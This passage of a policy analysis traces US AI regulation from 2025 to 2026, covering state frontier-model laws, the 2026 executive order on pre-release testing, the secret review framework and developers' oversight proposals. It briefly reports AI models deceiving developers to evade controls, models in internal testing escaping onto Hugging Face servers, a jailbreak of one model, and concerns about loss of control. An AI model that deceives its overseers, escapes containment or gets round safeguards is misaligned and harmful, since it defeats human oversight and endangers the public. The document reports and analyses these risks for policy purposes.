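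OpenAI made two other requests that could have made testing safer and easier. The first was for a general permission covering vetted foreign staff. Showing controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the United States can legally count as an export, so a company may need a licence before foreign researchers on its safety team can study a model's knowledge of chemical weapons. The second was for immunity for legitimate tests, under strict controls, of whether a model produces sexual images of children, since possessing such images is a crime even for a tester. Both requests fit OSTP's notice well, because each concerns a federal rule that hinders useful work.

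OpenAI wanted Congress and the administration to give CAISI more staff and have it report every year on its tests and partnerships. It also wanted sensitive technical data that companies gave CAISI to be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. An exemption might persuade companies to share more, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the tests were any good, especially if the annual report included little detail.

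Most of OpenAI's reply was about other subjects. It asked for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51. Its other requests covered tax credits, a reserve of raw materials and classified data centres. The trade association CCIA represented Google and Meta, and filed *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025).

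Consumer and privacy groups rejected the consultation's premise that federal rules hold AI back. Public Citizen's *Comment on OSTP's Request for Information* (2025) called it "misleading" because American companies led the world and had record valuations under those rules. That is a fair answer to the general claim, but OpenAI's two testing examples suggest that some individual rules are not well designed.

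Public Citizen wanted agencies to enforce existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights, credit reporting and the environment. It also asked for new laws, including mandatory testing before release and independent audits for "high-impact systems". It wanted federal standards to be a minimum, so that states could add stricter rules. *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* went further, calling the consultation a "dangerous inquiry" and asking OSTP to withdraw it.

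### The state laws on frontier models

While OSTP was collecting these answers, California already had a law of the kind OpenAI wanted to displace. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is a third state measure on frontier models.

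Both the California and New York laws mainly require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
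| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from Biden's order. These companies must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the law protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. It defines these risks to include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

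California requires companies to report certain incidents, including some in which nobody misused the model. For example, they must report if a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Federal officials had asked for research into such behaviour but had not required companies to report it.

Both state laws mostly require developers to write down what they do about severe risks, publish it and report when something goes badly wrong. Neither requires a licence or government approval before a release. The laws supply some of what safety advocates had asked for in Washington, and a developer with a good safety programme may find them fairly easy to follow. Their effect also depends heavily on companies writing good plans, because a company could satisfy much of the law by faithfully following a weak one.

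Before SB 53 passed, Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements. This was a state-level version of OpenAI's proposal to the White House, in which voluntary CAISI tests would replace the duties the state imposed.

### From the moratorium to the December order

Supporters of federal preemption first tried to get it through Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The White House supported the idea, according to IAPP. The Senate removed the provision from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

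Three weeks later the Action Plan offered a weaker substitute. Agencies would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funding, and could give less to states whose rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. In the same passage, the administration promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it didn't explain what made a law prudent. IAPP thought the administration had gone about as far towards a moratorium as it could without Congress, but OpenAI and Google had both asked for more.

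Anthropic disagreed with both companies and with the White House. In its reaction to the plan, it agreed that a patchwork of differing laws would be a burden and said it would prefer a single national standard. But it called the ten-year moratorium "too blunt an instrument" and opposed stopping states from acting if the federal government hadn't. The dispute was partly about timing, since Anthropic wanted federal duties in place before states lost their powers and the moratorium would have removed those powers first.

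Republican leaders tried again in the autumn, looking for a way to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. When that failed too, Trump acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025.

A President can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order had to work indirectly. According to AlgeriaTech's *Washington Draws a Line on State AI Regulation* (2026), it directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money, which took the Action Plan's funding idea a step further. SB 53 remained valid unless a court struck it down or Congress overrode it. The immediate effect was to give states a reason to hesitate before passing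 new AI laws, since they now risked a lawsuit and lost funding.

### The recommendations of March 2026

The order also required Sacks and Kratsios to write proposals for Congress, as Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework as Congress Weighs Competing Legislative* (2026) recounts. They published them on 20 March 2026 as the National Policy Framework. The four-page document contained 27 recommendations in seven areas, by the count in Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The areas included children's safety, free speech and jobs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) notes that the framework gave no details on how to turn the proposals into law.

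The framework was meant to displace state laws. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) quotes its request that Congress "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". The scope of that request depends on what counts as undue, but the framework was clearer about frontier models. According to Alston & Bird (2026), the White House wanted Congress to override state laws that regulate the development of AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be obvious targets because they put their duties on the companies that develop frontier models.

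The framework offered no federal replacement for those duties. It asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies had the technical capacity to understand frontier models, and it relied on existing agencies for oversight instead of a new regulator. Neither the states nor the federal government would then require a developer to publish a safety plan or report a serious incident. This was more generous to developers than OpenAI's proposal, which would have required a company to partner with CAISI to gain protection from state laws. It was also the result Anthropic had warned against. Google's March 2025 request was closer to the framework, since it had asked for preemption on frontier models without making it conditional on joining a testing programme.

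Google also had reason to like the framework's recommendation to bar states from penalising developers when someone else used their models to break the law. It closely resembles Google's argument a year earlier that developers shouldn't answer for their users' misuse. But OpenAI had also wanted protection from liability, and an administration that disliked state AI laws could have reached the same position without either company's help.

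The companies got part of what they wanted on copyright. The Action Plan had avoided the subject, but the White House now took the position that OpenAI, Google and Meta had pressed for, that training on copyrighted works is lawful. It then asked Congress to leave the question to the courts, so the developers still had to win their cases.

None of this changed the law. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes the framework as a non-binding list that gave executive agencies no instructions. Two days before the framework came out, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had published her own draft bill, the Trump America AI Act. Alston & Bird found that the bill generally shared the administration's priorities but differed notably on copyright and developers' liability, two of the subjects on which the framework most favored the companies. In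 *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), EDUCAUSE expected measures on child safety and jobs to move faster than preemption, which divided the parties, but saw no guarantee that Congress would pass any of these measures soon in a midterm election year.

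## April to early September 2026: the order on testing models and the framework written in private

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers use to break in. Anthropic did not intend to sell it to the general public. It gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, listed Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and said the project included $100 million in free use of the model. By 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations.

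Since 2023, the government had heard requests for models to be tested before release, including repeated ones from safety advocates. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all supported voluntary tests. But White House policy shifted only after Mythos. A developer was now holding back a finished product because of what it could do, and officials couldn't assume that the next developer would be as careful. *After Mythos*, a playbook by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reportedly shown similar abilities already. It put China about seven to eight months behind the American frontier, which left little time to prepare. Trump's later order doesn't mention Mythos, but the timing of the policy change and the way people in Washington explained it both suggest a link.

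Around the end of April, officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to receive new models before anyone else, but without the power to block their release. The White House cyber office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. A White House official dismissed talk of executive orders as "speculation". On 5 May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic.

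### What safety and security groups asked for

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Trump on 11 May to welcome his plan to screen frontier models and to suggest how to do it. The group's president, Brad Carson, referred throughout to the administration's "reported" intentions. He had apparently learned of them from the news, whereas officials had told three developers about them.

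The table compares the letter's main requests with those in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's playbook. The last column gives the terms of the order Trump signed on 2 June.

| Subject | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Rosen and Covino | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what faces review | Developers that spend $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earn $500 million a year from AI | Frontier models, including those that companies use only internally | Models above a classified threshold |
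| Dangers | Cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction at least; possibly deception, self-replication and automated AI research | Cyberattack, biology, loss of control and automated AI research | Cyberattack only |
| Government's technical lead | CAISI, at least as an adviser | CAISI, with at least $84 million a year | The NSA decides which models qualify |
| Compulsion | Federal contracts depend on passing; compulsory reports on cyber and weapons risks | Mostly voluntary agreements | None |
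| What the public learns | Methods, findings and annual reports, with exceptions for secrets | No specific request | No requirement |

Carson wanted the government to select companies for review rather than individual models. What an AI system can do depends on its underlying model, the computing power it uses and the software around it, so a threshold based only on the model may soon be out of date. Spending and revenue are easier to check. The high thresholds would exempt start-ups, but they would also miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

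Carson's proposal comes close to licensing developers that sell to the government, since they would have to complete the tests and receive a "greenlight" for release before they could get federal contracts. Developers would also have to report on cyber and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used for a similar purpose. Carson wanted Congress to create an office that could fine companies for not complying. The group had asked for considerably less in 2025, when it mainly wanted contractors to show that their models wouldn't help anyone make weapons of mass destruction.

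Carson also worried about how the government might use this power. An agency could be suing a developer, or in a contract dispute with it, while the agency's staff were reviewing the developer's next model. Carson asked for rules that would take those staff off the review. He also wanted independent researchers to take part alongside experts from the leading companies. He wanted Congress to write the system into law so that the next President couldn't easily undo it.

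He based his case for incident reporting on Mythos. Unauthorised users had got into the model in April, when Anthropic had not released it to the public, so a review just before public release would have come too late to help.

Rosen and Covino were also concerned that CAISI's agreements seemed to cover only models that a company meant to release. Developers typically use their most advanced models in-house first and may never release them. Those models could sabotage work or slip out of control before any outside tester had seen them, so Rosen and Covino wanted CAISI to negotiate access.

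Most of the playbook's other requests were for the government to do more itself. The NSA would help developers detect threats to their model weights, intelligence agencies would track Chinese progress, and a reserve of experts with security clearances would be on call for AI emergencies. The White House would also ask companies to devote some of their computing power to automated safety research. These requests imposed few requirements on developers, so they fit an administration that disliked regulation better than Carson's contract rule and fines did.

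### The order that Trump refused to sign

The White House shared a draft order with people in the industry late on 19 May, two days before Trump was due to sign it. SiliconANGLE (2026), relaying a Politico report, described a voluntary scheme in which developers would submit certain frontier models at least 90 days before release, a minimum delay of three months. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compares the May draft with the signed version, gives the period as up to 90 days, which would make three months the maximum. BGR, a lobbying firm, is probably right, since it quotes the draft directly and Axios also reported "up to".

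Trump called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before executives were due to appear with him on camera. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Nearly everything else reported about that day comes from unnamed sources.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, and David Sacks spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks had by then left his post as AI czar but was still advising Trump. Semafor, a news site, reported that the three persuaded the White House to drop the signing, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the Vice President's office. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, also reported that Sacks and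 Zuckerberg played a key role.

This is better evidence of influence than any comparison of texts, because several outlets named the same people and the conversations took place within about a day of the cancellation. It is still incomplete, since the outlets may have relied on some of the same informants and nobody has published what the three men told Trump. One of Axios' sources thought the main reason for the cancellation was that Trump "just hates regulation", in which case he may have needed little persuading.

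OpenAI supported the draft, according to one person who spoke to Semafor, and Axios found technology companies broadly in favour of testing. An industry source told Axios of two specific problems with the draft. It gave the Treasury a leading role in finding and fixing software flaws, a job usually done by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and NIST. The draft also left unclear whether a company that had given a model to the American government for 90 days could let allied governments test it during that time.

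Trump signed a revised order in private twelve days later. BGR found only two notable changes. The revised order cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, and it had the White House consult the head of NIST through the Commerce Secretary. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days. The Treasury kept its leading role.

Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director who had been Vice President Vance's counsel, called the result a "minor win" for the industry. He thought Sacks had delayed the order without changing it much. In his view, companies still had reason to fear that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

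### What the order set up

The text on the White House's own page bears the date 2 June 2026, although some press reports gave other dates. Its section on frontier models sets out a sequence that a developer can choose to enter:

1. Agencies create classified tests of models' cyber skills, and the director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
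2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days in the third step end when the partners get the model, though news stories commonly described them as ending at public release. The order puts no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer that gave them a month could have to wait two months between handing the model to the government and selling it to everyone else.

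The NSA was a natural choice for classified cyber tests because it defends government systems and breaks into foreign ones. Breaking into foreign systems could also give it a reason not to disclose flaws it can exploit. The text does not name CAISI, which OpenAI wanted to lead the reviews.

Developers also had little protection if they disagreed with a decision. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that officials had to share test results only "as appropriate" and had no deadline for replying. A company that doesn't know the threshold or its own score would struggle to argue that the NSA had made a mistake.

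Two clauses affect whether the scheme was voluntary. Under one, nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release, the assurance the industry most wanted. The other leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The government could therefore still restrict a model if another law gave it the power, and it did so ten days later.

The order also required a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. It collects reports of vulnerabilities from across industries and helps decide which to repair first. The White House did not name any company taking part.

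### Whether the summer's reviews were voluntary

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5. The ban applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Commerce had given it ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) later filed in court by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government. The group alleges that Commerce relied on an export-control power that the government had never before used to control access to an AI model.

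The letter did not explain the danger in any detail, so Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) relied on what officials had told the company verbally. Anthropic understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, that essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

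The government had also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. If Anthropic's account is right, cooperating before release did not protect the company afterwards, and officials could have applied the same standard to almost any frontier model. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and the government has never published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger was as small as the company claimed.

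In late June officials let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 of them by one count. The officials did not name the organisations or say how they had chosen them. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day after 19 days offline. Commerce Secretary Lutnick attached conditions in a letter seen by Reuters. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look actively for security problems and address them.

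On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked for a staggered release of GPT-5.6, according to two people who spoke to The Information. Two days later OpenAI confirmed publicly that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials who they were. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

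Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its own arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI also objected to its arrangement. Cybersecurity Dive quoted the company as saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer networks.

OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen Commerce take a rival's best models off the market in an evening. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), relaying reporting by Politico, describes industry representatives who were afraid to press the White House for answers in case they faced export controls next. An adviser to several frontier developers said the companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells". OpenAI may well have wanted the government to check GPT-5.6 anyway, but its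 consent under those conditions does little to show whether a developer could safely have refused.

Google's dealings with the government look less tense. The company said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and there is no public sign that officials delayed the release.

Control over who could use the models also shifted. Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the partners in both programmes. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House maintained that participation was voluntary, but the report fits OpenAI's public statements about GPT-5.6.

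Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico in late June that the government had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". That was an exaggeration even then, and the restrictions on both companies ended within two weeks. He was more convincing when he argued that because officials had dismissed AI risks, they had not hired the experts they needed or done the preparatory work, and were left with a system based on "vibes".

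The experience made the developers more eager for formal rules. By late June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both pressing the administration for a written review process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In its 12 June statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress created it by law and the process was transparent and fair. Its submission a year earlier had not asked for anything that strong.

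### A draft for three companies

None of the reviews in June or July took place under the framework that Trump had ordered, because officials were still writing it. His order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design it "with AI developers". It didn't require them to consult anyone else outside the government.

On 2 July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the talks covered benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to models at home and abroad. Later that month, the Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits, according to three people who spoke to The Information (杨, *报道：特朗普政府即将敲定AI自愿监管框架*). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) separately reported that the three developers had given feedback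 on a draft before the deadline.

The exchange very probably happened, since two outlets reported it and nobody involved seems to have denied it. The public doesn't know what the companies changed, because no one has published the draft, the edits or the final text. Without these, it can't make even the rough comparison that is possible between the 2025 submissions and the Action Plan.

The three companies made their edits jointly, although they compete fiercely and had disagreed in 2025 about chips, state laws and disclosure. To agree on a single document, they probably had to leave out whatever divided them and focus on shared aims, such as a predictable timetable and protection for their secrets. A joint text would also have been harder for officials to ignore than three conflicting ones. But large developers can also share an interest in rules that smaller competitors would find difficult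 to follow, and only someone who has read the edits could check for that.

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework had been "complete by the deadline" and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three. Those talks included staff-level meetings at the White House the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies as attending. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for the conservative Daily Signal, also lists Google.

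Forlini couldn't establish whether the companies saw a finished framework or a draft. If the White House official was right, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft first saw the text after three competitors had already helped edit it. They might still have been able to influence how officials carried out the framework.

### What people in the room described

The public knows about the framework's contents mainly through Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, whose sources had received briefings on the meetings. They described these terms:

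- A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though the text does not clearly define either.
- The framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once a developer has released them.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, only some employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
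- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Officials can learn more about what the public will get by testing an almost finished model, but the developer then has less time to fix a serious problem. Such tests also don't cover the months when the developer's own staff are already using the model, the gap Rosen and Covino had wanted CAISI to fill.

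Trump's order defines covered models by their cyber skills alone, so the exclusion of open models doesn't come from the order. The exclusion is also odd from a security point of view, because nobody can recall an open model, which makes a check before release more important for open models than for closed ones. Supporters could answer that open models were usually less capable than the best closed ones, and that the 2025 Action Plan had promised to let developers decide whether to release them.

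Excluding open models was probably not the main goal of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, since it subjects their flagship products to a review that competitors' open models can skip. Nvidia had a clearer motive, because people who run open models buy its chips. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff took part on 4 August and that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. This timing is very weak evidence that Nvidia influenced the decision, as officials may have made it earlier. The exclusion also may not be permanent, since Mitchell reported that officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering adding open models.

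### The case for publishing the framework

The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold, but not the framework. The White House official who spoke to Axios accepted this, but said it "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Three people told Axios that the administration had no plans to publish it.

Two critics with opposing concerns objected to the framework, whose secret rules neither could check. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wanted stricter oversight, feared that the rules would be too weak. It compared the framework to a safety rulebook and wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Fortune (2026) quoted that post alongside a complaint from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who feared that the rules would be too burdensome. Thierer called the arrangement a "de facto licensing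 regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything Biden had done.

The most constructive critic was De Mooy, a governance consultant. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepted that the government had good reason to review powerful models before release and to classify some technical details. She then proposed five things that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out:

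1. What makes a model subject to review? A developer should be able to predict this before it finishes training.
2. How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out? De Mooy wanted release to be the default unless officials cited a specific legal power to stop it.
3. Who chooses the partners that get early access, and by what criteria?
4. How can a developer challenge a decision? It should at least get written reasons and an appeal to a different authority.
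5. What will the public learn, and when? She suggested yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

Going by what Axios' sources described, the framework does badly on the first question, because no one can apply "state-of-the-art" as a standard in advance. On the third question, Axios couldn't find out who the trusted partners would be or whether any foreign government could qualify.

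De Mooy's best argument is the precedent of American export rules on encryption and computer hardware. For decades, those rules used published technical limits, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Companies knew when the rules applied to them without learning how the government would test their products. A published limit for AI would be harder to design because a model's cyber skill is harder to measure than key length, but officials could at least name the kinds of ability that trigger a review.

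Secrecy also affects competition. A company that has read the framework can plan its training and launch dates around the review, while one that hasn't may not learn what the government expects until it has a product ready to sell. Semafor reported a more immediate worry in the industry, that firms without a briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about, leaving their models unreviewed. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) applied the argument about competition to open-source developers, most of whom had no part in the preview. They had less to lose while open models remained exempt, but officials were already discussing an end to that exemption.

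On 9 September more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology led the group, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). It included Americans for Prosperity and R Street from the right, and Public Citizen and Free Press from the consumer movement. They argued in their letter that secrecy could strengthen the most powerful developers and that Congress should be involved. The breadth of the coalition suggests that groups wanted the framework published whether they favoured more regulation or less.

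### The case for keeping it private

The White House offered no public defence beyond the official's remark, so other people have had to supply the arguments. It declined to comment to Axios and did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons.

A columnist for Semafor argued that critics had misunderstood the framework's purpose. In the columnist's view, the reviews were valuable because officials would learn what a new model could do in attack and defence before foreign governments did, and it made sense to keep that knowledge quiet. The columnist said the reviews couldn't work like the approval of a new medicine, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe and private companies know more about AI safety than the government does.

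There are other reasons for discretion. If the government published exactly which tests counted, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign hackers could learn which abilities worried the NSA most. Companies are also more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to protect their secrets. Officials were setting up something new in two months, so they may have wanted to correct its mistakes before defending it in public.

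These are good reasons to hide test questions, scores and model weights, which the order already allowed officials to do, but much weaker reasons to hide how long a review can last, how officials choose partners or whether a company can appeal. A foreign intelligence service would gain little from knowing the appeals procedure. If the columnist is right that the reviews are mainly meant to give the government a head start, the public would also want to know that, because a completed review would then be no assurance that a model is safe.

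The issue became more pressing in July, when models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks OpenAI published a 37-page report. The same day, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, released their own analysis, concluding that about 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack. Protect Democracy contrasted this openness with the government's silence, which left researchers trying to prevent a repeat unable to tell whether the federal review tested for such behaviour. A review that begins shortly before release might have missed it anyway, because these models were still in testing.

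### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the criteria for choosing partners and the legal basis for the scheme. It did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds. When no documents came, it sued on 1 September.

The group argued that it couldn't wait for the usual timetable, because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months and each release might involve another secret decision. It also pointed to GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that depended on a law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to expire on 30 September, so Congress had to decide whether to extend it without knowing how the clearinghouse worked.

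Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) gave a more political reason. It accused the administration of using its regulatory power to set companies against one another and of retaliating against AI companies that limited the use of their technology. Carson had asked in May for conflict-of-interest rules to deal with that sort of risk. Without the text, nobody outside the process can tell whether the framework contains such rules.

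The first records arrived within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described 132 pages from OSTP with nearly everything of interest redacted. The pages showed that OSTP's head, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions, but revealed almost nothing about what they discussed. The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy later in September. But according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the National Cyber Director's office, which had sent the draft to the three companies in July, afterwards refused to hand over key documents about the framework.

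## June to September 2026: the developers' rival plans for federal oversight

While officials wrote their testing framework in private, four developers published their own plans. OpenAI's came out on 2 June, the date of Trump's order, Anthropic's on 10 June, Google's later that month and Meta's on 10 August. Much of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google proposed would need an act of Congress. But the White House had asked Congress in March for a national law and was already deciding how to test models, so the companies wrote for both Congress and the White House.

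### OpenAI: compulsory tests, no veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a nine-page blueprint for a federal law. It starts from the state measures on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois, which OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt nationally and then extend. The company called this "reverse federalism". Developers would have to:

- test for help with cyberattacks and weapons, for loss of control, and for progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI
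- publish their safety frameworks and reports on how they apply them
- report serious incidents involving released models
- secure their unreleased weights and protect employees who raise concerns

Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks, but states could still regulate other matters, such as children's safety and electricity.

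Adopting the state laws would probably have required little change from OpenAI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the stricter state bills had failed and the ones that passed mirrored what the industry was already doing. But OpenAI said these laws should be the foundation of a federal law and "not its endpoint".

Its main addition was a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before their public release. CAISI would check what a model could do, whether its safeguards worked and how much risk remained. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. But CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI didn't suggest how long the deadline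 should be. The requirement for evaluation would start only when CAISI had enough expertise and capacity.

OpenAI also wanted assessors certified by CAISI to periodically check the models that companies use internally. Rosen and Covino had wanted to close the same gap in oversight.

In its blueprint, OpenAI disagreed with the White House over who should do the testing. Trump's order let the director of the NSA decide which models qualified for review, whereas OpenAI wanted CAISI in charge. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), Chris Lehane told Politico that the company would try to persuade Trump to give the evaluations to CAISI. Lehane said that CAISI had the "sophisticated testing" needed and already had a close relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also worried that developers wouldn't know when a model reached the threshold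 for review.

The disagreement was fairly polite. Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right" and visited the White House the day after the blueprint came out.

The NSA was well suited to an order that covered only cyber skills, but OpenAI's blueprint also covered biology, loss of control and self-improvement, which are further from the NSA's work. OpenAI wanted national security agencies to lend CAISI their staff and data, so CAISI could have used the NSA's knowledge without the NSA running the process. OpenAI would also have had commercial reasons to prefer a civilian agency it knew well, especially one that couldn't stop a release.

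### Anthropic: a power to block, with limits

Anthropic (2026) wanted a government agency to be able to "block or deter" the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. Its Advanced AI Framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but the revenue and spending tests would exempt small companies.

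Those developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days.

They would also have to give an independent evaluator access to their best models and to the unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish its own view, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Anthropic recognised that companies might seek out a lenient evaluator. To address this, it suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes were high.

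For the blocking power, Anthropic offered a range of options. In one, an agency could act if:

1. the developer hadn't completed and published the required documents and evaluations
2. the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
3. the evaluator had too little time or access
4. the developer or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards

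Congress could limit this power by making the agency sue for a remedy, barring it from relying on its own view of the risk, and giving developers a fast appeal to the courts. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike. Anthropic published these ideas two days before the Commerce Department restricted the company's newest models, so they weren't a response to the restrictions, though the restrictions were a good reason to adopt them.

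Anthropic disagreed with the White House on state laws. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that the company had asked that Congress leave those laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. Even then, Anthropic wanted the federal law to override state rules only on the functions it took over, such as testing for catastrophic risks. Under its proposal, developers that complied with federal law could still be sued under state law.

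### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

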